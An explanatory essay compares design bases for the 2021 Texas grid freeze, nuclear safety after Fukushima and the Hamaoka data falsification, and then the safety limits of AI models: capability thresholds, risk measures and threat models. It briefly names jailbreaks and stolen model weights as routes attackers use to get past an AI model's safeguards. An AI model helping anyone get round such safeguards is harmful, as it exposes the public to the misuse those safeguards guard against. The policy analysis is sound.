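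Ice on a wind turbine's blades changes their shape, so they capture less energy. It can also unbalance the rotor enough for the controls to stop it. Ice cut the output of one 230 MW wind farm in Texas to 130 MW. Other turbines stopped because the air was too cold. Manufacturers sell equipment that lets turbines run at lower temperatures, but owners in Texas had not usually bought it.

At gas wells, the water that comes up with the gas can freeze and block the equipment. Producers also have to truck this water away, and wells can shut down automatically when the storage tanks fill. Icy roads stopped the trucks. Some producers closed wells in advance to protect them. At the worst point, gas production in Texas was 70 percent below its January average.

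For ERCOT, Southwest Power Pool and the southern part of MISO together, FERC and NERC counted 4,124 outages, reductions in output and failed starts at 1,045 generating units between 8 and 20 February. Gas-fired units made up 58 percent of the units affected and wind farms 27 percent. The causes look different when measured by the capacity out of service in ERCOT at the height of the emergency:

| Cause | Share of the 4,124 failures, whole region | Unplanned outages in ERCOT, noon on 15 February |
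|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 44.2% | 29,680 MW (66%) |
| Fuel | 31.4% | 4,194 MW (9%) |
| Mechanical or electrical faults | 21.1% | 7,432 MW (17%) |
| Other | 3.3% | 3,617 MW (8%) |

The regional figures count a small loss of output the same as the loss of a whole power station. They also include the Southwest Power Pool, where gas-fired units had far more trouble with fuel than with freezing. The ERCOT figures overstate the contribution of wind because they use each wind farm's maximum capacity, which it rarely produces. Even so, frozen equipment was clearly a bigger problem than fuel in Texas that day. Freezing may also explain some of the mechanical and electrical faults, which became more common as temperatures fell.

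According to FERC and NERC, protecting instruments, their sensing lines and transmitters, and turbine blades could have reduced ERCOT's capacity losses from freezing by 67 percent. At noon on 15 February, that reduction would have saved about 20,000 MW of capacity, as much as the largest load shed. About half of that capacity would have been wind farms, which would probably not have been running at full output, so the protection would have prevented much of the load shed but perhaps not all of it.

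### The loop between gas and electricity

Gas-fired power stations depend on wells, processing plants and pipelines, and much of that equipment runs on electricity. When utilities began disconnecting customers on 15 February, they also cut off some gas facilities. This reduced the gas supply to power stations and prolonged the electricity shortage. Denton, a city north of Dallas, lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

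Utilities kept lists of critical customers to spare from load shed, but most of the gas production and processing facilities that investigators surveyed were not on them. The form for applying to be listed, from the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the gas industry, stated that it did not apply to "field services". FERC and NERC think this could have discouraged producers from applying. ERCOT did not choose which customers to disconnect, and had not anticipated that its orders to shed load would reduce the gas supply.

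Power cuts and gas shortages did reinforce each other, but this loop did not start the emergency. FERC and NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* reports that 60 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel supply problems had failed or lost output by 14 February, before ERCOT ordered any load shed. In its summary of the final findings, FERC (2021) attributes 43.3 percent of the fall in gas production to freezing and other effects of the weather and 21.5 percent to loss of power, though one passage in the full report gives 23.5 percent for loss of power. Investigators could not determine how much of the power loss came from load shed and how much from lines brought down by the storm.

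Loss of power accounted for 18.1 percent of the gas production shortfall in the 24 hours from 09:00 on 14 February, and the load shed began about two-thirds of the way through that period. In the 24 hours from 09:00 on 17 February, when the shortfall was greatest, loss of power accounted for 21.6 percent. This small increase suggests that the load shed had a limited effect, although the amount of gas lost for this reason still rose as the total shortfall grew.

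Gas supply problems caused 27.3 percent of generating failures in the region. Loss of power accounted for 21.5 percent of the lost gas production. If it also caused 21.5 percent of the failures from gas supply problems, it caused about 6 percent of all failures, and load shed caused only part of that. This estimate is crude because it assumes that all lost gas mattered equally. Some power stations also lost their gas for contractual reasons. Only 29 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. The others could lose one or both when homes needed heating. The winter assessment counted units without firm contracts for both at full capacity, so it left out their dependence on the gas supply.

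### Failures above the design temperature

Most freeze-related outages across the region happened at temperatures the units were designed to withstand. FERC and NERC found that in 81 percent of these outages, the air was warmer than the unit's own ambient design temperature. The units involved had a combined capacity of about 63,000 MW.

About half of the units that froze were exposed to temperatures below their design limit at some point during the cold spell. Some of their outages may have been delayed effects, such as a pipe that cracked on the coldest night and forced a shutdown later, in milder air. The other half froze without ever being exposed to temperatures below their limit. Their owners' claims about what they could withstand were wrong, at least for the conditions they met, and a lower design temperature on paper would not have helped.

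One reason is that a temperature describes only part of the weather. Heating cables that protect a pipe in still air may not stop it freezing in wind. Freezing rain and snow can block air intakes and coat blades at temperatures well above the limit. A grid operator given only a temperature would have expected the unit to run in these conditions, so it is a weak defence for an owner to say that the rating was meant only for dry, calm weather. The wind was not unusual either. In the five severe cold spells that FERC and NERC compared, average wind speeds were between 10 and 15 miles an hour at the places they examined.

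Another reason is that many of the claims had barely been tested. Severe cold is rare in Texas, so a unit could run for years without anyone finding out whether its rating was right. The winter declarations that ERCOT collected from owners did not make up for this, since about 82 percent of the companies that had submitted one had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing.

Poor upkeep also contributed. At an 899 MW gas-fired unit in MISO's territory, 6 inches of uninsulated, unheated sensing line froze, which first cut the unit's output by 238 MW and later shut it down. At a 500 MW coal unit in the Southwest Power Pool, heating cables and insulation failed on part of the steam system. More than 40 percent of owners and operators in ERCOT and southern MISO told investigators that they had not adopted specific recommendations from the 2011 report or from NERC's guideline on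 winter readiness.

It is unclear how much each of these reasons contributed. They overlap, because an owner who never tests a unit in wind and cold is unlikely to notice a gap in its insulation.

### Deaths and losses

The Texas Department of State Health Services had confirmed 151 deaths by May 2021 and 210 by July. Its final count, reported by Insurance Journal (2022), was 246:

| Cause | Deaths |
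|---|---|
| Exposure to cold | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, for instance by interrupted dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

Of the people who died from exposure, 125 were aged 60 or older. The department identified deaths using death certificates, special reporting forms and informal reports that it verified, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). This method can miss a person whose heart failed in a freezing house if the doctor recorded only the heart failure.

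BuzzFeed News (2021) instead used weekly death figures from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal conditions. It estimated that the storm killed about 700 people in the week with the worst power cuts. The Daily Beast's *Texas Winter Storm Might Have Killed Five Times Number of People* gives the range as 426 to 978. Its headline compares the estimate with the early count of 151. The central estimate is a little under three times the final count of 246.

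The excess-death estimate is probably closer to the storm's full toll, because it does not depend on anyone having linked each death to the storm. But it is less precise, and the pandemic made it harder to estimate how many deaths to expect in February 2021. Neither figure separates deaths caused by the power cuts from those caused by the weather, which would have led to some road deaths even without the cuts.

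*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compares 1,174 Texas nursing homes that went through the same storm, 231 of which reported losing power or water. It links the loss of either service to a mortality rate 0.13 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.23.

Burst pipes and power cuts also left cities short of safe water, and authorities told more than 14 million people to boil it before drinking. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cited by FERC and NERC, put the direct and indirect losses to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion. Their much narrower estimate of $4.3 billion counted only the value of the electricity that customers did not receive, at $6,733 per megawatt-hour for businesses and $117.60 for households. The household figure is about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly an ordinary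 electricity price, so the estimate includes almost none of the harm of losing heat in a freeze.

Even on the narrow estimate, the economists calculated that Texas could justify spending up to $430 million a year on prevention if such a freeze came once a decade. At Andrew Dessler's estimate of once in 75 years, the limit would fall to about $57 million. If the true loss was $80 billion, a once-in-75-years freeze would justify about $1.1 billion a year, provided the spending prevented the whole loss.

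## What was changed to cope with events beyond the design basis?

After the two disasters, regulators raised design bases so that plants had to withstand higher waves or lower temperatures. Nuclear regulators also required means of coping that would still work if the new design basis proved too low. In Texas, the state and the national grid bodies relied mainly on raising the design basis.

The value of coping equipment depends on whether it can survive the event that makes it necessary. Suppose a flood overtops a plant's defences and melts the fuel once in 1,000 years on average. A higher wall might reduce this to once in 10,000 years, if engineers have correctly estimated how often floods reach each height. Portable pumps that work nine times out of ten would bring the same tenfold reduction without anyone needing to know how high the water might come. With both, a meltdown would happen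 once in 100,000 years on average. But if half the floods that overtop the wall also wreck the pumps, the pumps fail in 55 percent of those floods and reduce the risk by 45 percent instead of 90.

### Japan's new standards and Europe's stress tests

Japan's new nuclear safety standards took effect in July 2013. They require plants to be designed for a tsunami higher than any on record for the site, with seawalls and watertight doors to keep the water out. Owners must treat a fault as active if it may have moved in the last 120,000 to 130,000 years, and look back 400,000 years where the evidence is unclear. The standards also require mobile generators and pumps, kept away from the reactors, for accidents beyond the design basis. Existing reactors must meet the standards before restarting. Before 2011, the regulator had no clear legal power to impose new standards on old plants.

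The Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, shows the difficulty of relying on a sea wall. Its owner, Chubu Electric Power Company, built one 22 metres high after the Fukushima accident. The company's later studies for the regulator increased the design tsunami height to 25.2 metres, so it planned to raise the wall to 28 metres.

In the European stress tests of 2011 and 2012, regulators had plant owners increase the flood or the shaking in their analyses until something essential failed. This showed how much margin each plant had and where a slightly more severe event would have much worse consequences. The owners then assumed that the plant had lost all power or all cooling, whatever the cause, and worked out how long the operators would have to respond. This method works even if people can't agree on the probability of the event. The international reviewers still wanted a minimum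 design basis, and recommended that plants withstand natural hazards with a return period of at least 10,000 years.

France went furthest in acting on the stress test results. Its regulator required a "hardened safety core", a small set of equipment able to survive hazards well beyond the plant's design basis, and the national power company formed a rapid-response force to bring in people and equipment from elsewhere. The stress tests were mostly desk studies that owners did on their own plants in about a year, so they were better at finding missing equipment than errors in the owners' models.

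### Portable pumps in the United States

In March 2012 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, issued order EA-12-049, which requires operators to assume that an unspecified external event has cut off all AC power and normal access to cooling water. Under the industry's response, known as FLEX, operators first use installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally receive more equipment from two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix. Standard connections would have solved one of the problems at Fukushima Daiichi, where trucks carrying generators arrived at a site with almost no working switchboards.

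The order did not specify how severe a flood or earthquake the portable equipment had to survive. While owners were buying the equipment, they were also recalculating the hazards at their sites with modern data and methods, at the NRC's request. Some of the recalculated hazards exceeded the original design basis. In December 2016 the NRC's staff proposed a permanent rule that would have required reasonable protection of the FLEX equipment against the recalculated hazards.

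On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), the majority thought the staff had not properly considered the backfit rule. With some exceptions, this rule allows the NRC to impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if the safety gain is substantial and justifies the cost. The commissioners had approved protection against re-evaluated flood hazards in an internal memorandum in March 2015, but Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the majority held that such a memorandum could not create a binding requirement.

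The NRC majority directed the staff to decide plant by plant whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence in light of the re-evaluated hazard. It also said that much of the flooding and seismic work was already complete.

Both dissenters thought this too weak. Commissioner Stephen Burns wrote that the decision would "significantly weaken" the agency's most enduring response to Fukushima. Beyond Nuclear, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes Commissioner Jeff Baran in *NRC commissioners in partisan vote slash agency rulemaking* calling the decision "a complete U-turn for NRC". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) objected that plants could now rely on hazard estimates made when they were built, using methods that have since become obsolete.

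The majority had a reasonable procedural point, and reviewing each plant could in principle provide the same protection. But the staff's version would have required every owner to show that the equipment could survive the hazard as engineers now understood it, whereas the version that passed requires the NRC to justify each change. In the example of the overtopped wall, the staff's version would have made the owner check that the pumps survive instead of assuming they do.

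The rule, published in August 2019 as NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, added section 50.155 to the federal nuclear regulations and extended the 2012 order to future plants. Owners had two years to comply, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The commissioners also struck out requirements for drills and some requirements for training. NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* says the supporting guidance still includes drills as part of an acceptable way to comply.

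### Sorting events by frequency

The licensing changes that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would affect what engineers have to analyse in the first place. Draft guidance would sort events by how often they are expected to begin, with different treatment for each group:

- **Design-basis events** would keep the traditional pessimistic analysis.
- **Beyond-design-basis events** would get a realistic one. Analysts could assume that all equipment works unless the event itself has disabled it, but would have to evaluate the main uncertainties and any cliff-edge effects.
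- **The rarest events** would need no analysis, unless another regulation specifically requires it.

The NRC had first considered putting the middle group inside the design basis. It decided against this because plants had dealt adequately with events such as station blackouts under less demanding rules, and those rules would stay in place. New applicants would have to use the definitions, while existing owners could choose to. In August the NRC estimated that it would publish the final rule in December 2026.

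The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the wider proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. The NRC estimates the proposal would save itself and the industry up to $1.86 billion.

Sorting events by frequency makes sense for a stuck valve, because engineers have decades of records from hundreds of reactors, but it is riskier for external events. Sugino and colleagues compared older and newer source models and found that their estimates of how often a wave like that of 2011 would occur differed a thousandfold or more. An error that large could move an event from the design basis to the group that needs no analysis, where the check for cliff edges would not apply. Sorting by frequency therefore makes Section 50.155 more important, because it requires operators to prepare for the loss of power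 and cooling, whatever the cause.

### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquake

The clearest evidence on whether Japan has become better at setting design bases comes from the Hamaoka plant, and it suggests otherwise. The plant stands above the Nankai Trough, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and its reactors have been shut down since 2011. Chubu applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart Units 3 and 4. In September 2023 the Nuclear Regulation Authority approved Chubu's estimate of the strongest shaking at the site, 1,200 gal (AFP, on TerraDaily), but the company had manipulated the calculations behind it.

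Simulations of this kind contain random elements, so each run gives a different seismic wave. Chubu told the regulator that for each case it generated 20 sets of waves at random and used the one closest to their average. An account by a Japanese critic of nuclear power, Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, draws on the company's own report of March 2026 to describe what its staff did instead:

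1. From about 2012 they generated group after group of 20 waves, until the one closest to the average was also close to the one they wanted.
2. From 2018 they also chose the wave first, then created or selected 19 others that made it look average.

The waves came from a pool of more than 1,000, and in some cases nearly 30,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Suppose the strength of single waves follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The average of 20 random waves then has a standard deviation of σ/√20, or about 0.22σ. A company that generates 50 groups, using 1,000 waves, can expect the lowest group average to be about 0.5σ below the true average. With 1,500 groups, or 30,000 waves, it can expect the lowest to be about 0.75σ below. The second method could produce an even lower result, because in a large enough pool almost any wave can be grouped with 19 others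 that make it look typical.

A regulator who saw only the final 20 waves would have struggled to notice either method. Kamisawa argues that the regulator should at least have checked the supporting data and how the company produced them. Repeating some of the simulations with fresh random numbers would probably have exposed the problem.

The regulator's strictness seems to have prompted the second method. In May 2018 it asked Chubu to treat a fault just west of the plant as active and to make the more severe assumption that the part able to produce earthquakes began 5 kilometres down instead of 8. The strongest horizontal shaking the company then presented for this fault was 1,115 gal, 7 percent below the 1,200 gal in its design basis. Kamisawa guesses that the aim was to avoid going much above 1,200 gal. It is unclear how strong the design earthquake would have been if the staff had followed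 the stated procedure.

The manipulation may predate the new standards. In August 2009 an earthquake shook Unit 5 several times harder than the other units and partly exceeded its design limits. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) cites a source who said the manipulation may have begun during efforts to restart that reactor.

An outside committee of lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other improper practices, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee had too little material to judge the other 17. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that staff had felt pressured by senior management over delays to the restart. Whistleblowers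 inside the company had raised the matter in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers had dismissed their concerns.

### The regulator's response

The Nuclear Regulation Authority learned of the manipulation from a whistleblower in February 2025 and began its own investigation. It suspended the review of the restart that December, and Chubu made the case public on 5 January 2026. Two days later the regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the manipulation "a fabrication of screening data" (Jiji Press, *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*, 2026). According to The Star's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* (2026), the authority said on 14 January that it would order a detailed report from the company, and it had already warned that it might scrap the review.

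In September Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that investigators did not link either man directly to the manipulation, but that top managers had harshly reprimanded the permit team for slow progress. The departing president said the company would apply again after reforming itself. In late November Chubu submitted an improvement plan and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, as Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports. On 1 December Xinhua, citing Japanese media, reported that the regulator's secretariat had rated the violation at the most serious of its four levels and that a penalty was expected before the end of the year.

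The response was much firmer than NISA's in 2009, when its officials saw no urgency in TEPCO's estimates for the Jogan tsunami. The reactors were also still shut down, so they never ran on the basis of the false figures. The authority can also refuse a restart, as it did in November 2024 for Unit 2 at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast, because the owner could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

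But it took a whistleblower to expose the manipulation at Hamaoka, where a technical review lasting years had approved the 1,200 gal figure. Japan now requires a more severe design basis than it did before 2011, and its regulator is more willing to challenge the assumptions behind it. The regulator still depends on owners to do the calculations honestly, even though a higher result can cost them a great deal of money. The Hamaoka case shows that the review could miss this kind of manipulation for about a decade, though it doesn't show that other companies did the same.

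### Compulsory winter protection in Texas

In June 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which made weatherization mandatory for generating units and the gas facilities they depend on. Owners can be fined up to $1 million a day for serious violations. The Public Utility Commission's first rules required owners to repair what had failed in February and to adopt measures from the earlier reports. Later rules set a weather standard for each part of the state, based on the 95th-percentile wind chill averaged over 72 hours, which partly accounts for wind and duration. ERCOT now inspects units for compliance. Utilities must also list important gas facilities as critical customers, which addresses the loop in which load shedding reduces the gas supply and the gas shortage leads to more load shedding.

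Nationally, NERC wrote a mandatory standard for winter preparation, EOP-012, first drafted in 2022. NERC normally puts its standards to an industry vote, and two drafts of the current version failed. T&D World's *NERC Files Proposed Reliability Standard EOP-012-3* (2025) reports that NERC's board then used a special authority to meet a federal deadline. FERC (2025) approved this version and put it into force on 1 October 2025.

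### A design temperature based on a percentile

The standard gives every unit an Extreme Cold Weather Temperature, calculated from local records. NERC's *EOP-012-3* (2025) defines it as the lowest 0.2 percentile of hourly temperatures in December, January and February since 1 January 2000. If there are *N* such hours, and *T*(1) is the coldest, *T*(2) the next coldest and so on, then

Extreme Cold Weather Temperature ≈ *T*(*k*), where *k* = 0.002 × *N*

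NERC's *Calculating Extreme Cold Weather Temperature* (2024) gives an example with 50,000 hourly temperatures, or about 23 winters of data, in which the coldest 0.2 percent is 100 hours. Owners must recalculate the temperature at least every five years.

The 0.2 percent figure is a share of hours, not of years, so it doesn't refer to a 500-year event. A winter has about 2,166 hours, so on average more than four hours every winter are at or below this temperature, though they aren't spread evenly. If the 100 coldest hours in a local record all came from one storm as long as the one in February 2021, the design temperature would be that of the mildest of those hours. A unit could meet the standard and still stop during the other 99, when the need for heating is greatest.

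The starting date also matters, because it excludes the freezes of 1983 and 1989. The percentile is less demanding than the record low that FERC and NERC suggested for new plants after the 2011 blackouts. The definition also omits wind, freezing rain and the length of a cold spell, so other parts of the rules must provide any protection against these. NERC warns that missing data from the coldest hours can change the calculated temperature, while gaps in the mild hours hardly matter, and weather stations are most likely to fail during severe storms.

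EOP-012 defines a "critical component" as one that is liable to freeze, could cause the unit to fail, and is under the owner's control. It therefore still omits units' dependence on gas wells that can freeze, although Texas has its own rules for those wells. And because each unit has its own percentile, the standard does not give a grid operator an estimate of how many units might face temperatures below their limits on the same night.

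Defining extreme cold by a percentile nevertheless has advantages. One faulty reading affects a percentile less than it affects a record low, and an auditor can check the result because every owner uses the same formula. Grid operators also have, for the first time, a comparable temperature for nearly every large unit. An owner can still declare that a constraint prevents a unit from meeting the requirements. FERC has asked NERC to confirm that both these declarations and the definition are adequate.

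### ERCOT's new forecasts and the later storms

ERCOT was slower to change its demand scenarios. Its most extreme case for the winter of 2021/22 was 72,772 MW, about 4,000 MW below its estimate of what demand would have reached the previous February without power cuts. In late 2023 ERCOT replaced its seasonal assessments with monthly outlooks, which simulate many combinations of weather, demand, wind and breakdowns to estimate the probability of an emergency in each hour. This corrects the earlier omission of low wind from the worst scenario, provided the simulations let the same cold affect demand, wind and breakdowns together.

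In 2024 the Public Utility Commission also adopted a reliability standard for the whole grid. It requires enough capacity that load is shed no more than once in ten years on average. It also aims to keep any single event under 12 hours and small enough for utilities to rotate the cuts safely among their customers. The last two conditions respond directly to the long, unrotated cuts of 2021. They are a form of planning for failure because they address the severity of a shortage as well as its frequency.

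The Texas grid has since come through three severe storms without load shed ordered by ERCOT:

- **December 2022.** Demand reached about 74,000 MW, some 10 percent above ERCOT's normal forecast for that winter. ERCOT told the Department of Energy that the cold had stopped or reduced about 11,000 MW of thermal generation and nearly 6,000 MW of wind and solar. Dallas–Fort Worth airport had a low of about −12 °C.
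- **January 2024.** Demand reached about 78,000 MW, more than the estimate for February 2021. The low at the airport was again close to −12 °C.
- **January 2026.** Ice brought down local power lines, mainly in the east of the state, but generation was sufficient. The cold was again milder than in 2021.

These results are better than in 2021, and January 2024 is the most impressive because the grid met a higher demand than it had failed to meet three years earlier. But the airport's low in February 2021 was about −19 °C, seven degrees colder than in 2022 or 2024. As in January 2018, success in milder weather is weak evidence of how units would perform in deeper cold. Since 2021, owners have also added a great deal of solar power and more than 10,000 MW of batteries, which can cover short peaks. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the weatherization rules, and batteries would help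 much less in a freeze lasting several days.

During the December 2022 storm, utilities in the south-eastern US, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, had to disconnect more than 5,000 MW of demand. FERC and NERC again found that most of the units that froze did so at temperatures above their owners' stated limits. EOP-012 had not yet taken effect, so these failures are evidence against the voluntary system, not the standard.

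### Cost and the danger of preparing for the last disaster

Safety measures can also cause harm if they make electricity expensive or keep plants closed. The European Commission estimated in 2012 that upgrades after the stress tests would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or €10 billion to €25 billion in total. In Japan, the larger cost came from idle reactors. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi argued in 2019 that higher electricity prices after the shutdown had led people to heat their homes less, and that this had caused more deaths than the accident.

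This is a strong objection to shutting down a whole country's reactors for years while owners raise their design bases. It is a much weaker objection to cheap measures such as sealed doors, spare batteries and portable pumps. A regulator can require these within months and let the plant run while the longer argument about the height of the wall continues. Justice Miura thought something close to this should have happened at Fukushima Daiichi.

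The other objection is that regulators prepare for the disaster they have just seen. Japan's plants have higher seawalls, and Texas has better heat tracing. Neither would help much against a cyberattack, and insulation on a sensing line is no use on a still summer evening when demand is high and solar output is falling. FLEX is less open to this criticism because it is designed for a loss of power and cooling, which many different events could cause. But it depends more on people than a seawall does, because crews have to find the pumps, drive them across a damaged site and connect them in time. At Fukushima Daiichi, this took hours. In 2019 the commissioners removed several requirements from the rule, including the drills that would show whether an American crew could do better.

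## How are the safety limits of AI systems defined?

A nuclear plant's design basis is mainly a list of events the plant must survive, but AI developers usually define safety limits in other ways. Makers of automated vehicles describe the roads and weather their vehicles can handle. General-purpose AI models can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Their developers name the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and describe the attackers those safeguards should stop. They may also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

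### Operational design domains

An operational design domain resembles an ordinary design basis because it describes conditions outside the machine. The usual definition comes from J3016, a document of the engineering society SAE International, and covers location, time of day, roads and weather. For example, a taxi company might state that its cars drive themselves on mapped city streets at up to 70 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in snow.

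J3016 also sorts vehicles by what they do when they reach the edge of their domain. At Level 3, the system prompts a human driver to take over. At Level 4, the vehicle has to reach a reasonably safe state by itself, for example by pulling over and stopping. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere a person could, so its domain would have no edge of this kind.

This approach works only if the vehicle can recognise the edge of its domain in time. Falling snow is easy to detect, but a patch of ice under a bridge is not. The company must also have listed every condition that matters. If nobody considered low sun on a wet road, a car could be inside its stated domain and still fail to detect a pedestrian. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards, where nothing has broken but the system cannot cope with the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the domain and this standard into a vehicle's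 "viability domain", the region of operation in which it remains safe.

If engineers can state safety limits in measurable terms, a simple, separate system, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, can enforce them. A reactor's protection system, for example, needs only a few measurements and no detailed picture of the core. A car's guard could monitor speed and position. It is much harder to say what a guard should measure for a general-purpose model, which lawyers, children and hackers may all use. Developers often do not know where their customers will use these models, so much of the hazard analysis falls to the companies that build products with them.

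### Capability thresholds

The most common limit for general-purpose models is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are required. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies and puts capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

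OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create new ones. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

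In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. A commentary on the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this threshold extremely high. Sixteen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

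OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, though it had not proved it existed. Japan's nuclear regulator applied the same burden of proof when it refused to let the Tsuruga reactor restart because an active fault might lie beneath it. Unlike the regulator, OpenAI was judging its own product, the model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe harm. It also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The company calls the resulting margin a safety buffer, but the framework does not specify its size. If a model triggers an alert and the company judges that the model is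 still far from the critical level, the company may adjust the alert threshold. This makes sense if the alert was too sensitive, but a company could also adjust the threshold because it is under pressure to release the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons and one concerns sabotage by AI systems that companies or governments rely on. The fourth, for automated research, shows how hard it is to define an ability precisely. A model crosses it in either of two ways:

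- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress runs at twice its previous pace, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

The policy illustrates the second condition with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the condition does not apply if AI only maintains a pace that would otherwise have slowed. A model could therefore make research much faster than it would be without AI and still not meet the condition.

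### A measure of ability or a measure of risk

Other industries with dangerous technologies often set a tolerable level of risk, based on how severe a harm is and how likely it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

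Ziosi and colleagues found that developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, treating ability as a stand-in for risk. This shows whether a harm is possible, but often leaves out outside factors such as who might attempt it. A simple formula for the yearly frequency of successful attacks shows why that matters:

*R* = *N* × *s* × *f*

Here *N* is the number of groups a year that seriously try to use a model for an attack, *s* is the chance that a group gets past the safeguards, and *f* is the chance that the model's help then turns a failed attack into a successful one. With invented values of 10 for *N* and 1 in 100 for both *s* and *f*, the result is 0.001 attacks a year, or one every 1,000 years. A capability threshold concerns mainly *f*. If ten times as many groups try, the risk rises tenfold even though the model is no more capable.

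The developers' best defence is that nobody has good data for these quantities. Tsunami engineers had four centuries of records, and even that was too short a period. Developers can at least test a model's abilities before anyone misuses it, whereas an invented probability might look more precise than it is. Setting a tolerable risk also requires a political judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that people would be 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by automated vehicles than of deaths caused by human drivers.

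Some developers compare a model's risk with what other models already make possible, an approach known as marginal risk. Google DeepMind, for instance, may count the existence of similarly capable public models with weaker safeguards in favour of a release. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline shifts, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If each of ten releases adds 10 percent to the risk of the one before, every increase looks minor, but the last release carries about 2.6 times the original risk. A fixed baseline avoids this, and Google DeepMind uses one to define its critical levels for misuse, comparing what attackers could do with the model to what they could do without generative AI. But the company can still take other available models into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

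### The attackers that safeguards should stop

Developers have to design safeguards against misuse for an assumed attacker, much as engineers design a sea wall for an assumed wave. Security engineers call this assumption a design basis threat, and AI developers call it a threat model. It specifies who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would get access to the AI model. They might use the ordinary product and try to jailbreak it by finding a prompt that gets past its safeguards. Or they might steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run a copy without safeguards.

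For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind assumes attackers with low to medium resources. It recommends only moderate security against theft, reasoning that the groups who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model but recommends the same level of security, arguing that defenders could adapt after a theft and that stricter security would slow innovation. It therefore openly leaves a stronger attacker outside the limit, partly to avoid that slowdown.

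Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it then applied to its most capable models. It argued that the weapons scenarios it was concerned about involved many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument holds for that scenario, but not for a single well-funded group that needs only one stolen copy.

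An attacker, unlike a tsunami, can look for the weakest point and try again. Anthropic says it expects its safeguards to keep meeting its standard for the less advanced weapons threshold, but cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

### One threshold written as a design basis

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is detailed enough to set out in the same form as a design basis:

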